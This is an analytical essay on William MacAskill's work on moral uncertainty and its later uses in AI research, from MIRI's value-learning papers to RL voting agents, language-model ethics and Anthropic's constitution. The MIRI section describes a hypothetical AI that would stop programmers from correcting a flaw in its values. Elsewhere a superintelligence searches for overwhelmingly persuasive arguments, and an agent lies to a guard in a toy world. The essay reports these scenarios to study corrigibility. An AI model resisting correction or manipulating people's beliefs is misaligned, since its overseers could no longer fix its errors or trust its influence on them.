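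These cases lead to the idea of amplification. One theory is an amplified copy of another if it ranks options the same way but makes every gap between them larger by the same factor. MacAskill's example is Sophie, who values her family's welfare above that of strangers and then comes to think that everyone matters equally. She might decide that family ties add nothing, so her family matters only as much as strangers did before, or that everyone is kin, so strangers matter as much as her family did.

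Suppose someone valued a stranger's life at 1 and a relative's at 10. Every life is then worth 1 on the first view and 10 on the second. Anyone certain of either view would act the same way, but the two can lead to different choices under MEC. Suppose she has 20% credence in one of these views and 80% in a theory that forbids saving a life in a certain way and counts doing so as a wrong of size 1. If the 20% is in the first view, the expected value of saving the life is 0.2, which is less than the expected wrong of 0.8, so she shouldn't save it that way. If it is in the second, the expected value is 2, so she should.

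MacAskill borrows from the philosophy of physical quantities to explain how such copies could really differ. Some philosophers think that doubling the mass of everything would make a different world, even though all the ratios would stay the same, because they treat mass as a property each object has in itself. If choice-worthiness is like that, two theories can differ in how much of it they attribute to an act.

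Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that this only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere. Even with a universal scale, someone would have to divide their credence among weaker and stronger versions of utilitarianism, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism don't support any particular strength. MacAskill's partial answer is that if Sophie changed her mind because impartiality is simpler, the weaker version fits her reasons, and if she did so because it is arbitrary who her relatives are, the stronger one does. This works when someone moves between similar views, but it gives little help in comparing utilitarianism with a theory of rights.

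### Gustafsson's objection to avoiding comparisons

Gustafsson had once defended My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should follow whichever theory has the most credence, partly because it doesn't require comparing value across theories. To stop the result from depending on how one divides up theories, he and Olle Torpman proposed counting two views as one theory if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. That person would have to follow utilitarianism while being almost certain that it is false. Gustafsson gave up the rule for a different reason and doesn't find this objection fatal, since a theory with arbitrary details may deserve less credence.

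Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. If the paper favours T1, they will then choose between a risky act, worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and a safe act, worth 4 on both. If it favours T2, the risky act will instead be worth 1 on T1 and 5 on T2. My Favourite Theory requires the risky act in both cases. If T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper favours it, so always taking the risky act has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1 and, by symmetry, 3.4 on T2. Always taking the safe act is worth 4 on both, so My Favourite Theory requires a plan that is worse in expectation whichever theory is true.

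The Borda Rule and variance normalisation have the same fault, because with only two options they both select the one that the more credible theory ranks higher. Since it may seem odd that the paper's conclusion affects which choice the person faces, Gustafsson adds a version in which a random event determines this instead. With the same credences, the plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, while playing safe is worth 6.

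His argument applies to the Narrow versions of these rules, which score only the available options. The thesis tentatively prefers the Broad versions, but these need a measure to handle infinitely many options, and Gustafsson considers that addition ad hoc.

MEC avoids the trap as long as people keep the same exchange rates throughout. At a rate of one to one, the risky act is worth 3.4 and the safe act 4, whichever theory the paper favours. Gustafsson concludes that MEC might still be the best approach, even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. This supports the first claim in MacAskill's answer, but on weaker terms. MacAskill thought some comparisons were true, whereas Gustafsson's argument requires only that people be consistent.

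By 2019 MacAskill was also warning against drawing practical conclusions too quickly. Other philosophers had argued directly from moral uncertainty to verdicts on abortion and eating meat. MacAskill objected that moral issues interact. For example, a strict vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would, over 40 years, cost about as much as saving a life through charity, so someone unsure about both animals and the duty to give can't decide about meat without also considering that duty. He also pointed out that people can reasonably compare theories in several ways. This is in tension with his earlier advice to feel comfortable using intuitions, since the conclusion may depend on whose intuitions one uses.

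### Uncertainty about decision theory

MacAskill applies the same method to theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both it and a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a very accurate predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about what one will get, which is taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best results, which is taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both always brings $1,000 more.

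If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has one of $11,000. The evidential theory favours one box by $979,000, and the causal theory favours two by $1,000. If value is proportional to money, MEC favours one box once credence in the evidential theory exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. MacAskill allows for extra money mattering less to the rich, and says a credence of 2% would be enough for him. These two theories are easier to compare than ethical theories because they agree in all the ordinary cases where an act is evidence only of what it causes.

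MacAskill thinks this explains why people's intuitions favour different theories in different cases. When he imagines a case where the stakes are equal on both theories, with $20 possibly in one box and $10 certainly in the other, he feels almost no pull towards one-boxing, though he used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer". So the popularity of one-boxing may show only that people have a little credence in the evidential theory.

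Defenders of evidential decision theory also point out that one-boxers predictably end up richer. MacAskill replies with a case in which a person's choice is evidence about which decision theory is true. One-boxing saves 2 million lives on either theory, while two-boxing saves 1 million on the evidential theory and 3 million on the causal one. With 51% credence in the evidential theory, two-boxing has an expected value of 1.98 million, so one-boxing is better. But someone who uses the credences they would have after two-boxing, 40% in the evidential theory and 60% in the causal one, calculates that two-boxing has an expected value of 2.2 million. They take both boxes and predictably save fewer lives. This shows that evidential reasoning about decision theories can also leave people worse off. It counts against the evidential theory only if the same kind of reasoning should apply both to choosing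 between acts and to dealing with uncertainty about decision theories, which MacAskill finds plausible but doesn't prove.

He published the chapter in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2016. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and colleagues took the method in nearly the opposite direction, arguing that an altruist should often act on the evidential theory even if she has much more credence in the causal one. If many people elsewhere reason as she does, her choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes on the evidential theory but not on the causal one. The argument will persuade only people willing to let the stakes outweigh the credences, as in Doug's case.

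### Moral research and human extinction

MacAskill's claim that moral philosophy is a bargain relies on a standard method for valuing information. Suppose a foundation has $2.25 billion, which could save 1.5 million people from malaria or spare a billion chickens from factory farms. Its leader is 99% sure that helping chickens has no value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that sparing one is worth a tenth of a human life. Sparing the chickens then has an expected value of 1 million lives, so she should fight malaria. But if she could learn the truth first, there would be a 1% chance of discovering that sparing the chickens was worth 100 million lives, 98.5 million more than fighting malaria. The expected value of finding out is therefore 985,000 lives, which would justify spending about 40% of a fixed budget on it.

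MacAskill acknowledges that these figures are upper limits, because no amount of study will provide certainty. They measure the value of an answer, not the chance that research will find one. He adds in the thesis that a philosopher who spreads seductive but bad arguments could do great harm. The interview advises that individuals, philanthropists and governments should all spend "a lot more" on ethics. Supporting that advice therefore requires evidence about how often moral research changes people's minds for the better, which the examples don't provide.

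The claim about extinction uses the same reasoning. Even someone who thinks human survival is bad overall should help prevent extinction in the near future, in case people later find evidence that survival is good. The argument has three premises: the stakes are enormous, extinction is irreversible while survival leaves the choice open, and people will understand morality better in a few centuries.

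MacAskill's model assumes 2 × 10¹⁴ future people, or ten billion a century for two million years. Suppose someone has 80% credence that each new life is bad and 20% that it is equally good. Without further information, they should prefer extinction. But if 300 years of research would settle the question, waiting has an expected harm of 0.8 × 3 × 10¹⁰, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ lives, and an expected benefit of 0.2 × 2 × 10¹⁴, or 4 × 10¹³ lives, which is over 1,600 times as large.

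The model also assumes that people who learned that survival was bad would act on it, by letting humanity die out or at least shrink. Writers who give priority to preventing suffering often object that the worst futures are likely to be those in which the people in power don't care about the evidence or can't change course. On MacAskill's numbers, if there is more than about a 25% chance that humanity would carry on regardless, the expected harm of waiting exceeds the expected benefit, and someone who starts with his 80% credence should no longer want to wait.

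## From the thesis to the values of AI systems, 2014 to 2026

### Normative uncertainty in MIRI's research

MIRI's own papers soon connected the thesis to AI. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a research agenda MIRI released in December 2014, is about how to make AI systems that are more capable than people pursue goals that are good for humanity. It lists normative uncertainty as a "philosophical problem" and refers readers to MacAskill's thesis. The problem comes up in the discussion of value learning, which means building a system that learns what to value instead of writing its values in by hand. Soares and Fallenstein think nobody could write down everything that people want. A system told only to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects, because its instructions didn't mention that people would object. But even a system that learned exactly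 what its operators intend would be stuck if they asked it to do what they would want "if they were better people".

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) is one of six supporting papers listed in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In it, Soares considers a system that models its operators and predicts what they would decide if they knew more or had heard many moral arguments. Simulating years of human reflection would take a lot of computation, so the system might search directly for the arguments that would settle the operators' views. Soares worries that a powerful search for the most persuasive arguments could find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions.

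Allowing only valid arguments would require someone to define validity in ethics first. The operators can't simply label the arguments themselves, because they would label a bad but overwhelmingly persuasive argument as valid. Among people, an argument that persuades clever sceptics is often a good one, but Soares doubts that this would hold for arguments found by a superintelligence. MacAskill had worried in the thesis about philosophers who spread seductive but bad arguments, and a superintelligence would pose the same danger while being far more persuasive.

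Both papers cite the thesis, not the interview, and neither credits the interview with any influence. The same is true of a more mathematical note that came out of a MIRI workshop in May 2014, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2014) on 30 May, seven weeks after the interview. In that note, *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) ask how an AI should act when it is unsure which utility function is right. A utility function represents preferences by numbers, and averaging several utility functions raises the same problem that MEC has with theories that lack a common unit.

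They first rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1. They then define the loudness of each one as

loudness = (credence × original range) ÷ (the sum of credence × original range over all the utility functions)

where the range is the distance between the best and worst outcomes. Maximising the average of the original functions, weighted by credence, always leads to the same choices as maximising the average of the rescaled ones, weighted by loudness. Suppose an AI has 80% credence that it should make paperclips and 20% that it should make staples. If both functions run from 0 to 1, the loudnesses are 0.8 and 0.2. If the staple function runs from 0 to 10, they are 0.8/2.8 and 2/2.8, or about 0.29 and 0.71, and the AI makes staples.

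So the AI's choices depend on one number for each utility function, and a designer who picks credences and scales separately is specifying more than the decision needs. Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that credences have independent meaning, but they are less sure that people have intuitions about scale. They cite MacAskill's argument that comparisons of scale often make sense and reply that it is "far from clear" that they always do. Their doubt is stronger when an AI is learning another agent's preferences. If the only evidence is what that agent chooses, there is no reason to think its preferences would be twice as strong on one hypothesis as on another. The note is purely theoretical, and it identifies the arbitrary choice but doesn't explain how to make it.

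Soares and Fallenstein raise a different objection in the agenda. An agent that is uncertain about values has a reason to learn more about them, but it also has a reason to resist changes to the framework that handles its uncertainty, even if that framework is flawed. Suppose the range of 10 in the staple case was a programmer's mistake. The AI calculates that making staples is worth 0.71 and making paperclips 0.29. If the programmers corrected the mistake, it would make paperclips, which it now values less, so it has a reason to stop them. It would still welcome evidence about which product is right, because it is uncertain about that, but it is not uncertain about the scale. If it were made uncertain about the scale too, it would have a reason to protect whatever rule handled that uncertainty, much as in Weatherson's regress.

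MIRI calls the missing element corrigibility, a way of reasoning that leads an agent to accept correction because it may be flawed in ways it can't detect. The agenda describes only partial solutions. This objection matters more for design than any dispute over whether to use MEC or the Borda Rule, since it applies to an agent that uses either.

### MacAskill's own view of AI

MacAskill distinguishes three problems in *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. The control problem is getting an AI to do what its user wants, such as cleaning a room without putting the cat in the bin. Aligning AI with human values means working out what a whole society wants and combining those preferences. The third, which he calls the "actual alignment problem",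 is finding out what is right.

He thought people tend to confuse the last two, and he imagined someone a few centuries ago asking what society wants and counting only the preferences of white men. An AI that served those preferences would have preserved slavery. He was "by far the most worried" about the question of what is right, because he expected most people to assume some form of relativism and never ask it. He also thought that small differences between moral views could matter enormously once technology removed most practical limits. Today, giving people what they want and giving them good experiences usually lead to similar actions, but the best possible universe might look very different depending on which one is the goal.

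MacAskill wanted humanity to put the question off rather than program an AI with MEC. He thought people should first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a very long time on moral philosophy, perhaps a million years, while keeping as many options open as possible. He called this the long reflection. Though he was sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths, he said it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell very capable AIs to work out what is right and do it. In his view, AIs should offer arguments and perhaps new experiences, while people should make the judgements and hand decisions over to AI only gradually, if at all.

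MacAskill's plan for a long period of reflection extends the interview's argument about extinction, that people should survive and keep their options open because they may learn more. But the plan relies on people to judge arguments produced by AI, which Soares considered dangerous. Even a reflection meant to last a million years won't help if a persuasive bad argument ends it early. MacAskill thought events were very unlikely to follow his plan.

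He also expected some moral uncertainty to remain at the end. He mentioned dividing resources among moral views in proportion to credence as one option, but preferred to leave that decision to people who had thought about it for longer. Splitting resources this way avoids comparing stakes across theories, but it only works for goods that can be divided, so it wouldn't help a robot that has time to reach only one of two burning rooms.

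### Reinforcement-learning agents that vote

In a 2017 article in *Minds and Machines*, Kyle Bogosian made the first proposal for machines that act under moral uncertainty. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023), his two main reasons were that engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about ethics will find it hard to cooperate on a machine that follows one theory, and that any single theory is unlikely to be the right one. He ran no experiments but set out a procedure that largely follows the thesis. It merges comparable cardinal theories, gives ordinal theories Borda scores, normalises the variance and averages the results, weighted by credence.

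*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) applies ideas from the thesis to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The thesis is about single choices between whole options, whereas a learning agent takes many small steps that affect which choices it faces later. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore estimated, for each moral theory, the total choice-worthiness that would follow from each step, given what the agent was likely to do afterwards.

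They tested the agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so switching is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Their deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes, so switching is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. MEC's choice here depends on the units each theory uses. If X is 5 and the agent gives the theories equal credence, switching has an expected value of −1 and doing nothing has −2.5, so the agent switches. Multiplying the deontological theory's values by ten doesn't change its preferences, but it lowers the expected value of switching to −5.5, so the agent does nothing.

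Their first alternative was Nash voting, named after John Nash's idea of an equilibrium between competing players. A separate learner represents each theory and has the same budget of votes, which it can spend for or against any action at any step. It learns to spend them in whatever way best serves its theory in competition with the others. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.

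This went wrong in the basic trolley world. There was only one decision to make, so both theories used all their votes on it, and the theory with more credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the theories learned to save votes in low-stakes cases, and the stakes began to affect the outcome.

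A second world added the option of pushing a large man in front of the trolley, and put two people on the side track.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

When X is large, switching is an obvious compromise, like splitting the drug in Susan's case. Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never led to switching, because the theory with slightly more credence could always secure its preferred option. The agents sometimes compromised when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it faced, so tactical voting caused part of the problem.

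Their other method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by setting each theory's votes to its preferences, rescaled to equal variance. With X at 10 and equal credences, the options in the table score 0.49 for switching, −0.21 for doing nothing and −0.27 for pushing. The trained agents also chose to switch when the credences were fairly close. Ecoffet and Lehman measure a theory's variance across all the situations the agent may face, so its votes are stronger when more is at stake for it. The Narrow version in the thesis can't reflect such differences in stakes when there are only two options, as Gustafsson's objection showed.

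Variance voting failed when they added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. It was never the best option under either theory, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched. In a simplified version with a single decision, equal credences and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, the agent switches once X exceeds about 6.2, but adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 32, so the agent never switches. The doomsday action increases the spread of utilitarianism's values so much that, once they are normalized, the difference between one death and ten has little effect on the vote.

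This violates Contraction Consistency, the condition MacAskill gave up for the Borda Rule, but the violation is more worrying here because real agents will nearly always have some catastrophic action available. Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this example, but a theory that favoured doomsday would bring the problem back, even if it had only a tiny credence. Nash voting gave the same answer with or without the doomsday action.

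A further problem arises only when the agent takes a sequence of actions. In another world, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Under a standard training method, utilitarianism's votes favored lying because they were calculated as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. Deontology then outvoted utilitarianism on the push, so the agent lied and saved nobody. That outcome is worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by basing each theory's votes on a prediction of what the agent would actually do next.

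They also rejected picking a theory at random in proportion to its credence. An agent that draws again at every step will eventually follow a theory with 0.1% credence, and if that theory favours shutting down the internet forever, the agent will do so.

These experiments provide only thin evidence. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, wrote the theories' values by hand and used tiny worlds. Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable policy, and where training was unstable, they chose the result that looked most representative. They also constructed a case in which variance voting would switch back and forth forever. The failures are more informative than the successes, since a method that fails with two theories and three options is unlikely to improve with more of both.

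### Moral theories in language models

In the other experiment, Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of a language model on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined their outputs using a version of Bogosian's procedure with equal weights. On a test of everyday moral judgements, the three models were right 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the time, and the combined system was right 82.3% of the time. Three doctoral students in philosophy agreed with the combined system on 14 of 16 pairs of cases, and on 13 with Delphi, an earlier model trained directly on common-sense judgements.

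The improvement doesn't show much about moral uncertainty, because averaging several imperfect classifiers often beats each of them. The training data were also a poor match for the theories. For instance, the utilitarian examples rated only the wellbeing of the person described, not of everyone affected. The test left out moral dilemmas, where a rule for moral uncertainty would matter most. All three students said neither system would help an expert, and two said the same for non-experts, because neither gave reasons.

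Meanwhile, preference learning, a more common method of training AI, turned out to already use one of MacAskill's rules, the Borda count. In this method, a model learns to score options from people's choices between pairs of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the people differ in ways the data don't record, the method implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count. In one of the paper's examples, the data omit the annotators' incomes, and the result favours high-income applicants.

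The voters here are people with different preferences, not theories in one person's mind, but the Borda Rule's weaknesses should still apply. In MacAskill's example, adding a second identical bus changed the winner. Many near-copies of one answer in a training set could presumably change a model's scores in the same way, even though nobody deliberately chose that voting rule.

### Fanaticism and context

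Three later papers are purely theoretical. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the problem that Doug faced, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision. In its example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person who will certainly die without help, and the left-hand room has a 50% chance of containing four people. Going left is worth −1 and going right −2 under utilitarianism, but −10,000 and −1,000 under a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger. With 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in the duty, the expected values are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so under MEC the robot goes right.

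They call a rule fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with no more than that much credence that dictate the ranking. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however low. One alternative is to ignore the most extreme valuations of each option, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and average the rest. If the share is 10%, the robot ignores the strict duty and goes left. With that share, the rule resists fanaticism from theories with up to 10% credence but not from theories with more. The other is to choose the option with the highest median valuation, weighted by credence. This rule is never fanatical.

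Under the median, a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice, whatever is at stake according to the others, a serious drawback that Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. The median also gives the wrong answer in the simplest case in the thesis, Jane's choice between foie gras and risotto. Most of her credence is in the view that the two are equally good, so their medians are equal and the rule is indifferent between them. Ignoring extremes has the same result if her doubt is small enough. Both rules avoid fanaticism by discarding the reason for taking moral uncertainty seriously.

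Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences in moral theories vary with the situation and the action. In their example, a robot in a country under blockade must choose between saving a patient in the right-hand room and saving a supply of insulin in the left-hand one. Saving the insulin is better by utilitarian standards only if the blockade lasts, and the robot has little time to forecast whether it will. They therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for the left-hand room and rescale the credences to sum to 100%. Credences of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology become 13% and 87% for that room but stay the same for the other.

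They prove that this can overrule a unanimous preference. In their example, one version of utilitarianism assigns left a value of 1 and right a value of 0, and another assigns them 4 and 3, so both rank left higher. But if the credences in the two versions are 60% and 40% for left, and 13% and 87% for right, left has an expected value of 2.2 and right 2.61, so the robot goes right.

Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which they say admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, even though each department admitted a larger share. The comparison seems to count against them, since the departmental figures are the better guide to how Berkeley treated women. A simpler approach would keep the credences fixed and treat the blockade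 as a factual uncertainty. This would lower the value utilitarianism gives to saving the insulin, and no unanimous preference could then lose.

In the remaining paper, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) question whether rewards are the right way to represent morality at all. They use "metanormative theory" to mean the study of what normative concepts are and how they relate, not rules for acting under moral uncertainty. They point out that good and bad come in degrees, whereas right and wrong do not. A reward is a number, so it suits good and bad better than right and wrong. They also object that a trained agent can justify its actions only by saying that it maximised its reward, which is similar to the philosophy students' complaint about the language models.

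### What a developer asks of its models

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, in which it asks them to approach moral questions as open, to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework, and to treat handling that uncertainty well as an ethical task in its own right. The constitution doesn't assign credences to a list of moral theories or give a formula for combining them. Anthropic leaves the weighing to the model's judgement, within a few absolute prohibitions.

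Anthropic also asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, even when its reasoning reaches unusual conclusions. If an argument's conclusion seriously conflicts with values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. This default offers some protection against both fanaticism and the persuasive bad arguments that Soares feared. But it would also have protected the conventional morality of a slave-owning society, so it depends on people continuing to correct the values that the model treats as shared.
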